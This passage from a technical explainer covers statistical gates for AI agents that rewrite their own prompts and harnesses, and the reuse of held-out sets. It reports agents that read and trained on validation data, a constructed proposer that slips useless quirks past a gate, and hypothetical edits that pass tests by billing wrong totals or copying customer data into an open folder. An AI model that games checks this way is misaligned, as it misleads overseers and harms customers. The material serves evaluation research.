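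Shawn sets $\lambda$ to one half and $\alpha$ to 0.05, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the gate accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, since seven bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6. If the candidate loses one task before reaching 20, it needs ten wins, because nine bring the wealth to only 19.2.

| Tasks lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
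|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed, sign test at 5% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Wins needed, PACE | 8 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 |

The line about running the tests had seven wins and four losses, which would leave the gate with a wealth of 1.07, close to its starting value. Even if all seven wins had come first, the wealth would have peaked at 17.1.

Stopping early is safe. If the edit has no effect, every bet is fair, and the average wealth stays at 1 whatever the stopping rule. Wealth can't fall below zero, so if it reached 20 more than one time in twenty, a gambler who always stopped there would average more than 1. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the results are checked. This result, called Ville's inequality, also covers harmful edits, since the bets are then worse than fair.

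The test requires the extra wins in the table because it allows stopping at any time. The fixed bet can also make it miss real but modest improvements. With $\lambda = 1/2$, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the discordant tasks. A candidate that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but six wins and four losses reduce the wealth to 0.71, and running more tasks would usually shrink it further. A smaller bet would eventually detect this candidate but would take longer to accept a very good one.

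Shawn notes that the 5% guarantee covers one fixed candidate, not a whole run. If a proposer submits 100 useless edits, PACE may accept up to five of them on average. Shawn also tried a correction for repeated testing across rounds, but it was so strict that it sometimes rejected the only real improvement.

### PACE with and without a real gain

Shawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models solving grade-school math problems. A second model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round. The gate used 40 selection tasks to accept or reject each edit, and Shawn used 120 audit tasks to identify false promotions.

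In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so the proposer could make one very large improvement by removing it. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | False promotions | Audit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
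| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

In every run, PACE accepted only the real improvement. On the larger model, greedy acceptance sometimes accepted a seriously harmful edit, and the standard deviation of its gain across runs was 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. Shawn considers the 20-point difference in the averages to be within the noise of five runs. By stopping early, PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations on the 1.5B model. A sign test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well as PACE in this experiment.

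When there was no large improvement to find and the agent's answers were somewhat random, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false promotions according to the audit. PACE accepted at most one edit in three runs of any model. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. The 3B model lost nothing, although none of its accepted edits had helped, so most of them were probably harmless.

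These experiments favour a strict gate because the only real gain was very large. When Shawn planted a milder instruction whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, even though 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

### Whole runs with smaller gains

In the preregistered study described above, where each real improvement was much smaller, Hu and Tang compared four rules for deciding whether to accept the best of a round's four candidates. The first two were greedy acceptance and the sign test at the 5% level. The third chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. The fourth used a threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs. The table shows the average audit gain in points over eight runs.

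| Setting | Selection tasks | Greedy | Sign test | Choose, then confirm | Calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 16 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 16 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 16 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 16 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| TREC, 1.5B | 64 | 18.5 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 64 | 19.8 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 15.8 |
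| Banking77, 1.5B | 64 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 64 | −1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.9 |

None of the three rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 tasks, the sign test missed 7.4 points of the available gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger one.

The sign test did prevent false promotions. With 16 tasks, it accepted only three edits in 32 runs, and none lowered the audit score, whereas greedy acceptance made 19 harmful promotions. With 64 tasks, 5 of the 28 edits that passed the sign test were harmful, against 34 of 111 under greedy acceptance. But the greedy loops also collected many small gains that the test rejected. A candidate needs at least five wins to pass, which on 16 tasks is a measured gain of 31 points. The larger model gained 14 points on TREC over an entire greedy run, so a single good rewrite would need a lot of luck to pass.

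The threshold that makes sense also depends on the proposer, which a fixed 5% level ignores. Let $\mu$ be the average true effect of a proposed edit, $s$ the standard deviation of those effects and $e$ the standard error of one comparison. If the errors of different candidates are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept the top candidate when its measured gain exceeds

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

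In the pilot runs for TREC with the smaller model, later rewrites lowered the score by 9.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. For a standard error of 7.9 points, typical of 16 tasks, the formula gives a threshold of about 12 points, close to the 13 that a 5% test would require. First rewrites raised the score by 5.6 points on average, which gives a threshold of minus 5 points. The formula would therefore accept a first rewrite even if its measured score fell by almost 5 points, while the 5% test would still require a gain of 13.

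Hu and Tang's calibrated rule also accounts for the error that candidates share, and it never accepts a candidate that scores lower than the incumbent. On isolated decisions with 16 fresh tasks, it gained 0.28 points per decision on average, while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. PACE gained 0.02, because a 16-task set rarely produces eight more wins than losses. The calibrated rule's advantage disappeared in whole runs, possibly because those runs reused the selection set, so incumbents with luckily high scores were harder to beat and greedy acceptance was already stricter.

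Hu and Tang did not run PACE itself over whole runs, but they tried a version with an adjustable bet in small exploratory experiments. This version accepted nothing with 16 tasks, and with 64 it ended between 2 and 10 points below greedy acceptance on TREC. On Banking77 with the smaller model, most rewrites did harm, so accepting nothing was better than greedy acceptance.

### Testing the best of several candidates

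Picking the best of four candidates and then testing it on the same data also raises the false-positive rate above the test's stated rate. If four useless edits each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the best of them will pass about 19% of the time. The figure is lower for similar edits, because their results are correlated, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates. For PACE, with four candidates, that raises the required wealth from 20 to 80, or eleven straight wins instead of eight. Choosing a candidate on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half also avoids the problem, but the test then has only half as many tasks.

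Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a gate called BranchCert, described in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, that applies one error level to the whole batch. It runs all the candidates through the tasks in the same random order, so it can reuse one set of incumbent scores for every comparison. It stops when it can either identify a good enough candidate or rule them all out. On six recorded loops in which a model rewrote its own prompt, the version that used the fewest evaluations needed an average of 19.4% of those possible and made no wrong decision.

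BranchCert guarantees only the result the gate would have reached by running every candidate on every task in the selection set, so a candidate that happens to suit those particular tasks still passes. The method reduces the number of runs needed to use a large selection set, but doesn't make a small one more representative.

### An error budget for the whole run

A team that wants to avoid even one false promotion needs a limit on the whole run. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires with a test, and share a total error budget $\delta$ among all the tests in a run. One of their schedules gives the $k$-th test the level

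$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These levels never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the run lasts. If each test is valid on its own, the chance of accepting even one edit that doesn't help is therefore at most $\delta$. Every test uses up part of $\delta$, including those that reject the candidate. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A candidate with no losses would need six wins to pass a sign test on the first attempt and twelve on the tenth.

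Wu and colleagues first tried this on a small numerical problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A gate that accepted any gain on eight sampled tasks made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The budgeted gate made none and finished with a success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the first gate, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test of each candidate, with no shared budget, also made no false promotions and used slightly fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate.

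In four further simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% under the ordinary test to 0.2% or less. But almost all the false promotions it prevented were edits with no effect. The budgeted gate also missed more good edits, so its final results were worse in all four. Wu and colleagues calculated that a weak but real improvement with a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level would have less than a 5% chance at the level used for the tenth test.

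Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran the broadest comparison of these gates in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They improved an agent's harness over 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples and 300 test examples. Their own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad edits among those it accepts, rather than the chance of accepting any bad edit. Each accepted edit allows a looser test later. TRUST also counts an edit as bad only if it lowers the score by at least ten points. The table gives the test gain in points, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the better of two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine.

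| Benchmark and model | Greedy | PACE | TRUST | Statistical Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 5.8 |
| DROP, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| DROP, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| APPS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 0.0 |
| APPS, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 10.8 |

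The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three edits between them in 60 runs. This is partly because of the shared budget, but also because both versions use general-purpose bounds, which require far more evidence than a sign test. With 200 tasks and a significance level of 2.5%, the Hoeffding bound in the better version requires a measured gain of 19 points. A sign test would require seven or eight points if the share of discordant tasks were the same as the billing agent's.

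PACE beat greedy acceptance in two of the six settings and lost in four. Its average gain was 22.4 points, against 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 24.8 for TRUST. TRUST's lead over greedy acceptance is little more than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Still, PACE lost much less here than the sign test did in Hu and Tang's runs, probably because 200 tasks are enough to detect many of the useful edits.

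The difference in false promotions was much larger. On average, 46% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept were no improvement, compared with 3% for TRUST. Yet the greedy agents ended up nearly as good, so most of these edits must have done little harm or been outweighed by the good ones. However, greedy runs dropped an average of 5 points from their best score to a later low, which matters if customers use every new version.

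### A strict rule in use

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind while developing *Veritas*, a harness for writing verifiers, which are programs that check whether an agent has completed its task. They ran 32 rounds of proposed edits and scored each by how well the resulting verifiers agreed with official verdicts.

In the last seven rounds, an edit had to pass a test and then a second run. Several verdicts could come from the same task, and a verifier that misread the task might get all of them wrong, so the test treated each task as a unit. It randomly swapped the old and new results of whole tasks 10,000 times and counted how often chance produced as large an improvement. If $p$ was below 0.05, the developers ran the comparison again. They adopted the edit only if the pooled $p$ from both runs was below 0.05 and the second run also showed an improvement. The second run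 protects against a lucky run of the model, but not against validation tasks that happen to suit the edit.

No edit passed the strict rule. The harness's four accepted edits all came from earlier rounds with looser rules, and the two that affect its published results only had to raise the average score without making any benchmark worse. The later edits were different and may not have been improvements, so this doesn't show that the strict rule was wrong. But at least one rejected edit, which made the agent declare the evidence each check in a verifier relies on, contained an idea that the developers wanted. They later replaced this requirement with a list of the available evidence at the top of the agent's instructions, and the list became one of the harness's three main components.

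### When a test is worth its cost

There is little reason to skip the test when running a candidate takes far less time than producing one. Wu and colleagues also used their gate while training an image classifier. Producing the candidates for one round took 70 minutes of training, and comparing the best one with the incumbent on 25,000 sampled images took 32 seconds. The gate accepted the first candidate, which won 3,941 discordant images (those that only one of the two models classified correctly) and lost 954. It rejected the second, which won 401 and lost 405, even though that candidate had made a small gain on the development images.

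For agents, testing a change usually takes longer than proposing it, because a proposer can write a new line for a prompt in seconds but a single task may take the agent many minutes. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) used the Statistical Gödel Machine as the basis of a gate for harness edits, but left the gate out of the live runs on software bugs because it took too long.

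A test also helps little if the selection set is too small to detect the gains a team expects. The billing firm could run a sign test on its 50 tasks, but the test would reject most six-point improvements. If a bad line in the prompt does little harm and is easy to remove, the firm would probably do better to accept promising edits greedily and check their combined effect on its audit set. It should be stricter about an edit that lets the agent issue refunds without confirmation, where one false promotion could do more harm than several missed improvements.

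How strict the test should be also depends on how often the proposer's changes help. Early in a run, when the starting prompt is poor and most rewrites help, a strict test mainly delays progress. It becomes more useful later, when most rewrites do harm. A pilot run with a large audit set can show when that change happens. Hu and Tang found that the pilot's results carried over fairly well to another model on the same task, but not to a different task.

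## Using the same held-out set again and again

A statistical test protects a gate against luck only if the candidate doesn't depend on the tasks used to test it. This is true on the first night of the billing firm's loop. By the tenth night, the proposer has a record of which of its earlier edits passed, and those results depended on the particular 50 bugs in the selection set.

Suppose three of the 50 bugs involve currency rounding, which rarely causes trouble in practice. With a line of advice about rounding, the agent fixes all three, and the line passes the gate. The proposer receives only the pass result, but that result makes it more likely to write more advice about rounding. Its next edits will suit these 50 bugs better than the bugs the agent will meet later, even though the proposer has never seen any of the 50. The danger of adaptive reuse is that each decision carries a little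 information about the selection set into later candidates.

### Learning a test set from its verdicts

Machine-learning competitions had this problem long before coding agents did. On Kaggle, for example, entrants submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and a public leaderboard scores each entry on hidden labels. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how an entrant can climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the prediction task.

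Suppose the labels are yes or no and the leaderboard uses 4,000 of them. The entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and builds the final entry by taking a majority vote of the kept sets on each label. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on the 4,000 labels, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 1,000 random sets, a rough calculation puts the final entry at about 61% on the leaderboard, while its accuracy on any other labels is still 50%. Submitting the luckiest of the 1,000 sets would give less than 53%, so most of the false gain comes from combining information from the earlier scores. The entrant needs to know only whether each set scored above 50%.

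A greedy loop can do something similar to this attack by accident when it accumulates edits that each passed partly by luck, although an ordinary proposer doesn't run the attack itself.

### Counting the possible outcomes

The standard defence is to limit how much information the proposer gets about the selection set. Suppose the gate's verdicts are its only information about the set, and the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance. Each sequence of verdicts then leads to one final agent. With 100 accept-or-reject verdicts, there are at most $2^{100}$ final agents, and in principle one could list them all before looking at the selection set.

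For any single agent on that list, the selection score is an ordinary sample of its performance. If there are $N$ agents on the list and $n$ tasks in the set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every agent's score is within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true success rate. The agent that the loop actually produces is on the list, so the guarantee covers it too, however cleverly the proposer used the verdicts.

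The required number of tasks grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is why the method works. The table gives the number of tasks that would guarantee an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence.

| What the proposer learns | Possible outcomes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 740 |
| 100 verdicts, at most 5 of them acceptances | 79 million | 4,400 |
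| 100 verdicts of any kind | $2^{100}$ | 14,600 |

A gate that rarely accepts changes reveals much less about the held-out set than one that accepts half of them, because most of its verdicts are predictable. More detailed feedback reveals more. In VERSE, the list of validation tasks that an edit fixed or broke can by itself carry 50 bits or more per round.

These are worst-case figures that also cover deliberate attacks, so an ordinary loop may need far fewer tasks. But no agent benchmark in the previous sections has a selection set anywhere near 4,400 tasks.

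### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues turned this idea into a way of using one held-out set many times. They had begun the formal study of the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Under the 2015 method, analysts may do whatever they like with the training data, but they can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a value with carefully chosen random noise added.

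For the billing agent, Thresholdout would compare an edit's gain on the development set with its gain on the selection set. As long as the proposer's gains carried over, Thresholdout would keep answering "yes", and the proposer would learn almost nothing about the selection tasks. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the selection set, provided the number of times the proposer overfits is at most quadratic in that size.

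The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no single task has much influence on the reply, the proposer can't fit its edits to individual tasks. But the guarantees need a lot of data. One of the paper's general bounds requires more than 400,000 examples to keep the error below ten points with 95% confidence.

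A second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the held-out data without adding noise. It relies on the counting argument above. If nearly all the answers are the expected ones, a short message can describe the whole exchange.

Blum and Hardt applied the counting argument to leaderboards. Their Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin $\eta$, and it rounds the score to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, a score can rise only about 20 times however many entries someone submits, so the Ladder never gives away much. Its error after $k$ entries is at most on the order of

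$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

whereas the majority-vote attack can push an ordinary leaderboard's error up to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies the second figure by ten and barely changes the first.

In practice, a margin is hard to choose beforehand, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that requires a gain of one standard error. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version had only a small bias, while the bias of Kaggle's method grew quickly with the number of entries. They then replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, but this was an easy test because the entrants had hardly overfitted.

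Blum and Hardt suggest a reason for that. Entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry is well above their best one are in effect running the Ladder themselves. A greedy gate that returns only its verdict is similar but has no margin. SkillOpt's gate also gives the proposer the size of any drop in score.

The Ladder's guarantee weakens if one entrant uses many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A firm faces much the same problem if it runs several proposers against one selection set and lets them share what they learn.

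### REUSE

The Ladder keeps published scores accurate, but a gate has to determine whether one version is better than another. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines the counting argument with the sign test in a gate called REUSE. REUSE guarantees with 95% confidence that every edit it accepts during a run is a real improvement, even though it uses the same selection set throughout. The guarantee requires that the proposer receive no information about the set except which candidate, if any, the gate accepted.

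In each round, REUSE runs a sign test on each of $K$ candidates. If several pass, it accepts the one with the largest measured gain. The level of the test depends on the round $t$ and on the number $p$ of edits accepted so far. Each comparison gets an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $p$ acceptances among the earlier rounds, and $K^p$ counts the possible choices of winning candidate in those $p$ rounds. Their product is the number of possible histories. Another factor of $K$ covers the candidates in the current round. The leading terms in $t$ and $p$ ensure that the budgets across all rounds and histories sum to no more than $\alpha$.

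If $\alpha = 0.05$ and each round has eight candidates, the budget in round 1, where the only history is the empty one, is $0.05/(2 \cdot 2 \cdot 8)$, or about 0.0016. If half of that goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain, the sign test's share is 1 in 1,280. The chance of ten straight wins under a fair coin is 1 in 1,024, which is above that limit, so a candidate that loses no tasks needs eleven wins.

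By round 10, after two acceptances, there are $\binom{9}{2} \cdot 8^2 = 2{,}304$ possible histories. The significance level of the sign test has fallen to about 1 in 973 million, so the candidate needs 30 straight wins to pass.

| Round | Accepted so far | Possible histories | Level of the sign test | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,280 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 70,400 | 17 |
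| 10 | 2 | 2,304 | 1 in 973 million | 30 |

Earlier acceptances make it so hard for later edits to pass, because rejections alone leave only one possible history. The billing agent fails on 23 of its 50 selection tasks, so no edit could win the 30 tasks required after two acceptances.

The requirement is less extreme with more tasks. If there are 2,000 tasks and a tenth of them are discordant, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about 2.7 points in round 1 and 4.5 points in the last row of the table. Picking one candidate on the development set and testing only that one also lowers the requirement, from 11 straight wins to 8 in round 1 and from 30 to 21 in round 10.

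Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that can defeat any gate that compares a standardized gain with a fixed schedule of thresholds, if those thresholds rise too slowly. The proposer attaches a different useless quirk to each of many small, genuine improvements. Each time the gate accepts an edit, the proposer learns that the attached quirk happens to suit the selection set. Once it has collected enough of these quirks, it submits an edit made up only of them, and the gate accepts it. The proof covers only this type of gate and uses graded scores instead of pass or fail, so a better-designed pass/fail gate might not need to be as strict.

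### Many false promotions, same final gain

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification problem where evaluation takes little enough compute to run 200 rounds. The task was to predict from map data whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a standard machine-learning program, each altering at most two settings. The selection set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and they measured the true gain on an audit set of 50,000. They ran each gate 30 times at each selection-set size.

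The table compares REUSE with greedy acceptance of the best candidate and with two gates based on McNemar's test. The first gate tests every candidate at the 5% level, as PACE does. The second, a *Bonferroni* gate, divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 comparisons in the run but does not correct for adaptive reuse.

| Gate | Audit gain, 2,000 examples | Edits accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Overstatement | Audit gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions in 30 runs |
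|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 |
| 5% per candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, the greedy gate accepted 390 edits, 75 of which were not improvements. REUSE accepted only 97 edits, all of which were improvements. Even so, the two methods produced equally good final programs on average, about seven points better than the starting program.

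The simplest explanation is that most of the false promotions did very little harm. The worst one lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and a later round could reverse it. Some may not have been harmful, because even an audit on 50,000 examples can't reliably distinguish a very small gain from a very small loss. The other 315 edits easily made up for the losses.

However, the comparison doesn't show that a strict gate has no drawback, because REUSE also searched differently. Its proposer worked on a draft using 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when it looked clearly better on them. In a follow-up with the same settings, this led to about four tests per run on the selection set. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate every round, which accepted only 30 edits in 30 runs with 2,000 examples. The Bonferroni gate accepted 38 and gained just 2.35 points, so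 a strict gate without the drafting would probably have fallen well short of greedy acceptance.

With 2,000 examples, REUSE had about the same average gain as greedy acceptance, but only because four of its 30 runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points. The other 26 averaged about 6.5 points, half a point less than greedy acceptance. The four may have done better because a draft could change several settings before it had to pass a test. No run of any other method gained more than 7.44 points, which suggests that they all got stuck at about the same place.

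The experiment also leaves unclear how much harm adaptive reuse did. After 200 rounds on the same 2,000 examples, the greedy gate overstated its gain by only 0.43 points, and some of that is ordinary luck in picking the best candidate. The Bonferroni gate does not correct for adaptive reuse, yet it made no false promotions. REUSE's guarantee is valid because it counts histories, but the experiment does not show that this prevented any error that a simpler correction would have allowed.

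The guarantee is still useful because it lets REUSE certify a minimum total gain from the selection set alone, without an audit. Comparing the final version directly with the first version certified an average gain of 3.10 points with 2,000 examples and 5.33 with 10,000, and the true gain was at least as large as the certified gain in all 60 runs. Adding up the certified gains of the individual edits gave only 0.92 and 2.67 points, because this method subtracts a margin of error from each edit's gain.

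### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with less overfitting than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) recounts that when researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scores were lower overall, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over to the new ones. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

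Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that good strategies are short. A researcher may look at hundreds of validation scores but usually ends up with a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of model, an optimizer and a learning rate. That list is too short to hold much information about the quirks of particular validation examples.

They tested this with Claude Opus agents that developed models for eight datasets, including census records, images and text. An agent trained a model, received its validation score, changed the training code and tried again. Whenever the score reached a new high, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set or the earlier code, then built a model from that summary. For 38 of the 41 new highs, the rebuilt model's validation score was within 5% of the original's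 or better. Agents given a blank summary scored only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the rebuilt models' improvement came from the summaries.

One strategy for training a small language model could be compressed to 16 tokens without loss. At eight tokens, the summary was too short to include the batch size and two details of the architecture, and performance dropped sharply.

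In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On new data from all eight datasets, it did as well as, or slightly better than, agents that saw the full scores, so the exact scores seem to have been of little use. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent mostly chooses between strategies whose effects are large enough to show up in one bit of feedback.

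One-bit feedback also allows a formal guarantee on the difference between validation and new-data scores. Each run was limited to 50 attempts and seven new highs, which leaves about 14 million possible histories for the last new high. On the five classification datasets, which had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, the guaranteed maximum difference ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences were at most 1.9 points. The guarantee is much weaker for the summaries. If each of 32 tokens could be any of 100,000, the same formula allows a difference of about 20 points on 5,000 examples. The success of the short summaries is therefore evidence for the explanation, but the proof covers only the one-bit runs.

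The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues tried to make them. Told that their only goal was to maximize validation performance, they reached 102 new highs, and at 38 of these the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. The instruction was only part of the cause, because these agents could also open the validation examples and used them for training. In several tasks, the researchers also used a much smaller validation set, with 200 images for CIFAR-10 instead of 5,000, or made some of the labels wrong on purpose. The 38 cases therefore show what happens when a validation set leaks, but provide little evidence about an agent that sees only scores or verdicts.

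The overfitted gains were lost in compression, even with 128 tokens. The rebuilt model fell clearly short at all 38 of the overfitted highs and at only 6 of the other 64. A team could check its own loop by having a fresh model rebuild an agent's improvements from a short summary and seeing whether the gain returns. This requires one more build and one more evaluation, and a failure may only mean that the summary left out something important.

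How well these results apply to agent harnesses depends mainly on the size of the selection set. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for every dataset in their main runs. A gate for agents may have 50 tasks or fewer, so many more of its verdicts are due to chance, as they were in Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection tasks. An agent's instructions can also grow far beyond 32 tokens, which leaves room for many rules that each suit one or two of the selection tasks.

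### What the remedies cost

**Fresh tasks** remove the problem completely, because earlier verdicts contain no information about them. A firm that receives new bug reports every week can get them easily, but writing each task and its tests by hand takes a lot of work. If the billing firm used 50 new bugs in each of 30 rounds, it would need 1,500.

The firm can manage with far fewer bugs by changing the held-out set only after an acceptance. Until then, a proposer that sees only verdicts has received nothing but rejections, so it would have written the same candidates if the gate had rejected them all without running the tasks. A run with five acceptances would need at most 300 bugs. The firm would still have to allow for the number of candidates it tests on each set, since one of many useless edits may pass by luck.

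The gate can give the proposer coarser feedback by returning only the verdict. This has almost no downside, and it did no harm in the one-bit experiment. The proposer can no longer tell a near miss from a severe failure, but it can still use complete traces from the development set. A small selection set remains just as noisy, though coarse feedback keeps the proposer from fitting that noise closely.

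A loop can test fewer candidates on the held-out set by first screening them on the development set, as in the REUSE experiment. This also saves money. Screening works less well when the development set is small, as in CoTrace, or when the proposer has already studied it. Waiting until a draft contains several changes also reduces the number of tests, but a harmful change can then pass along with the helpful ones.

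**Restricted edits.** Another approach is to make it harder for the proposer to write edits that fit only the tasks at hand. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, do this for agent harnesses. Their proposer may change any part of the harness, but the loop puts several limits on how it does so:

- The number of separate edits in one candidate has a cap, which shrinks as the run goes on. Large early candidates can try out new mechanisms, and small later ones make it clearer which edit helped.
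- A second model reads each candidate before the evaluation and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- The loop measures how much the score of the unchanged harness varies between runs. A candidate may not fall further than that below the best score so far.
- If a candidate makes the agent use more tokens, its score has to rise enough to justify them.
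- When a component has brought no gain for some time, the loop suggests that the proposer delete it.

Xia and colleagues improved a harness on 120 legal tasks, which the loop used both to write edits and to choose among them. They then tested it on 40 other tasks from the same benchmark and on three different benchmarks of office work.

| Version | The 120 reused tasks | 40 new legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
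|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| All restrictions (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |

Without restrictions, the loop got the highest score on the tasks it reused, but the harness was hardly better than the original on other kinds of work. With all the restrictions, the harness gained only 1.1 points on the reused tasks but 3.9 on the other benchmarks, and the agent used about a third fewer tokens than the unrestricted one.

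On new legal tasks, though, the two harnesses scored within 0.3 points of each other, a difference too small to measure reliably with 40 tasks. The unrestricted edits improved similar tasks by two points, so they had adapted to that kind of legal work and not just to the 120 tasks. A firm whose agent will only do one kind of work would gain little accuracy from these restrictions, although it would still use fewer tokens. The restrictions are more useful if the work is likely to change.

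The billing firm could start by returning only verdicts, which takes a small change to its code. It could also replace the 50 selection bugs after an acceptance whenever it has enough new ones. If its engineers check the 100 audit bugs after every run and adjust the loop until the result looks good, they are reusing the audit set adaptively, and that set needs new bugs too.

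## What the score leaves out

Suppose the billing firm has dealt with every problem described so far. It has thousands of bug reports, uses fresh ones for each decision, and knows that a new edit raises the share of repairs that pass their tests by six percentage points. The edit may still make the agent worse. The firm wants correct, secure billing software that its engineers can afford to run and maintain, and passing tests is only a stand-in for that.

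### Four ways to gain without improving

A real gain in the score can hide a problem in at least four ways:

- The tests accept wrong behaviour. An edit tells the agent to catch any error in an invoice calculation and bill the customer's previous total instead. Many of the old reports describe crashes, and their tests check only that the program produces an invoice. More repairs pass, and some customers get last month's bill.
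- The score omits a property that matters. An edit has the agent copy the live customer database into its workspace so that it can reproduce bugs with real data. Its repairs get better, but the copies sit in a folder that every contractor can open. Cost and maintainability can suffer unnoticed too, for instance if the agent passes more tests by attempting every repair five times or by pasting the same fix into a dozen files.
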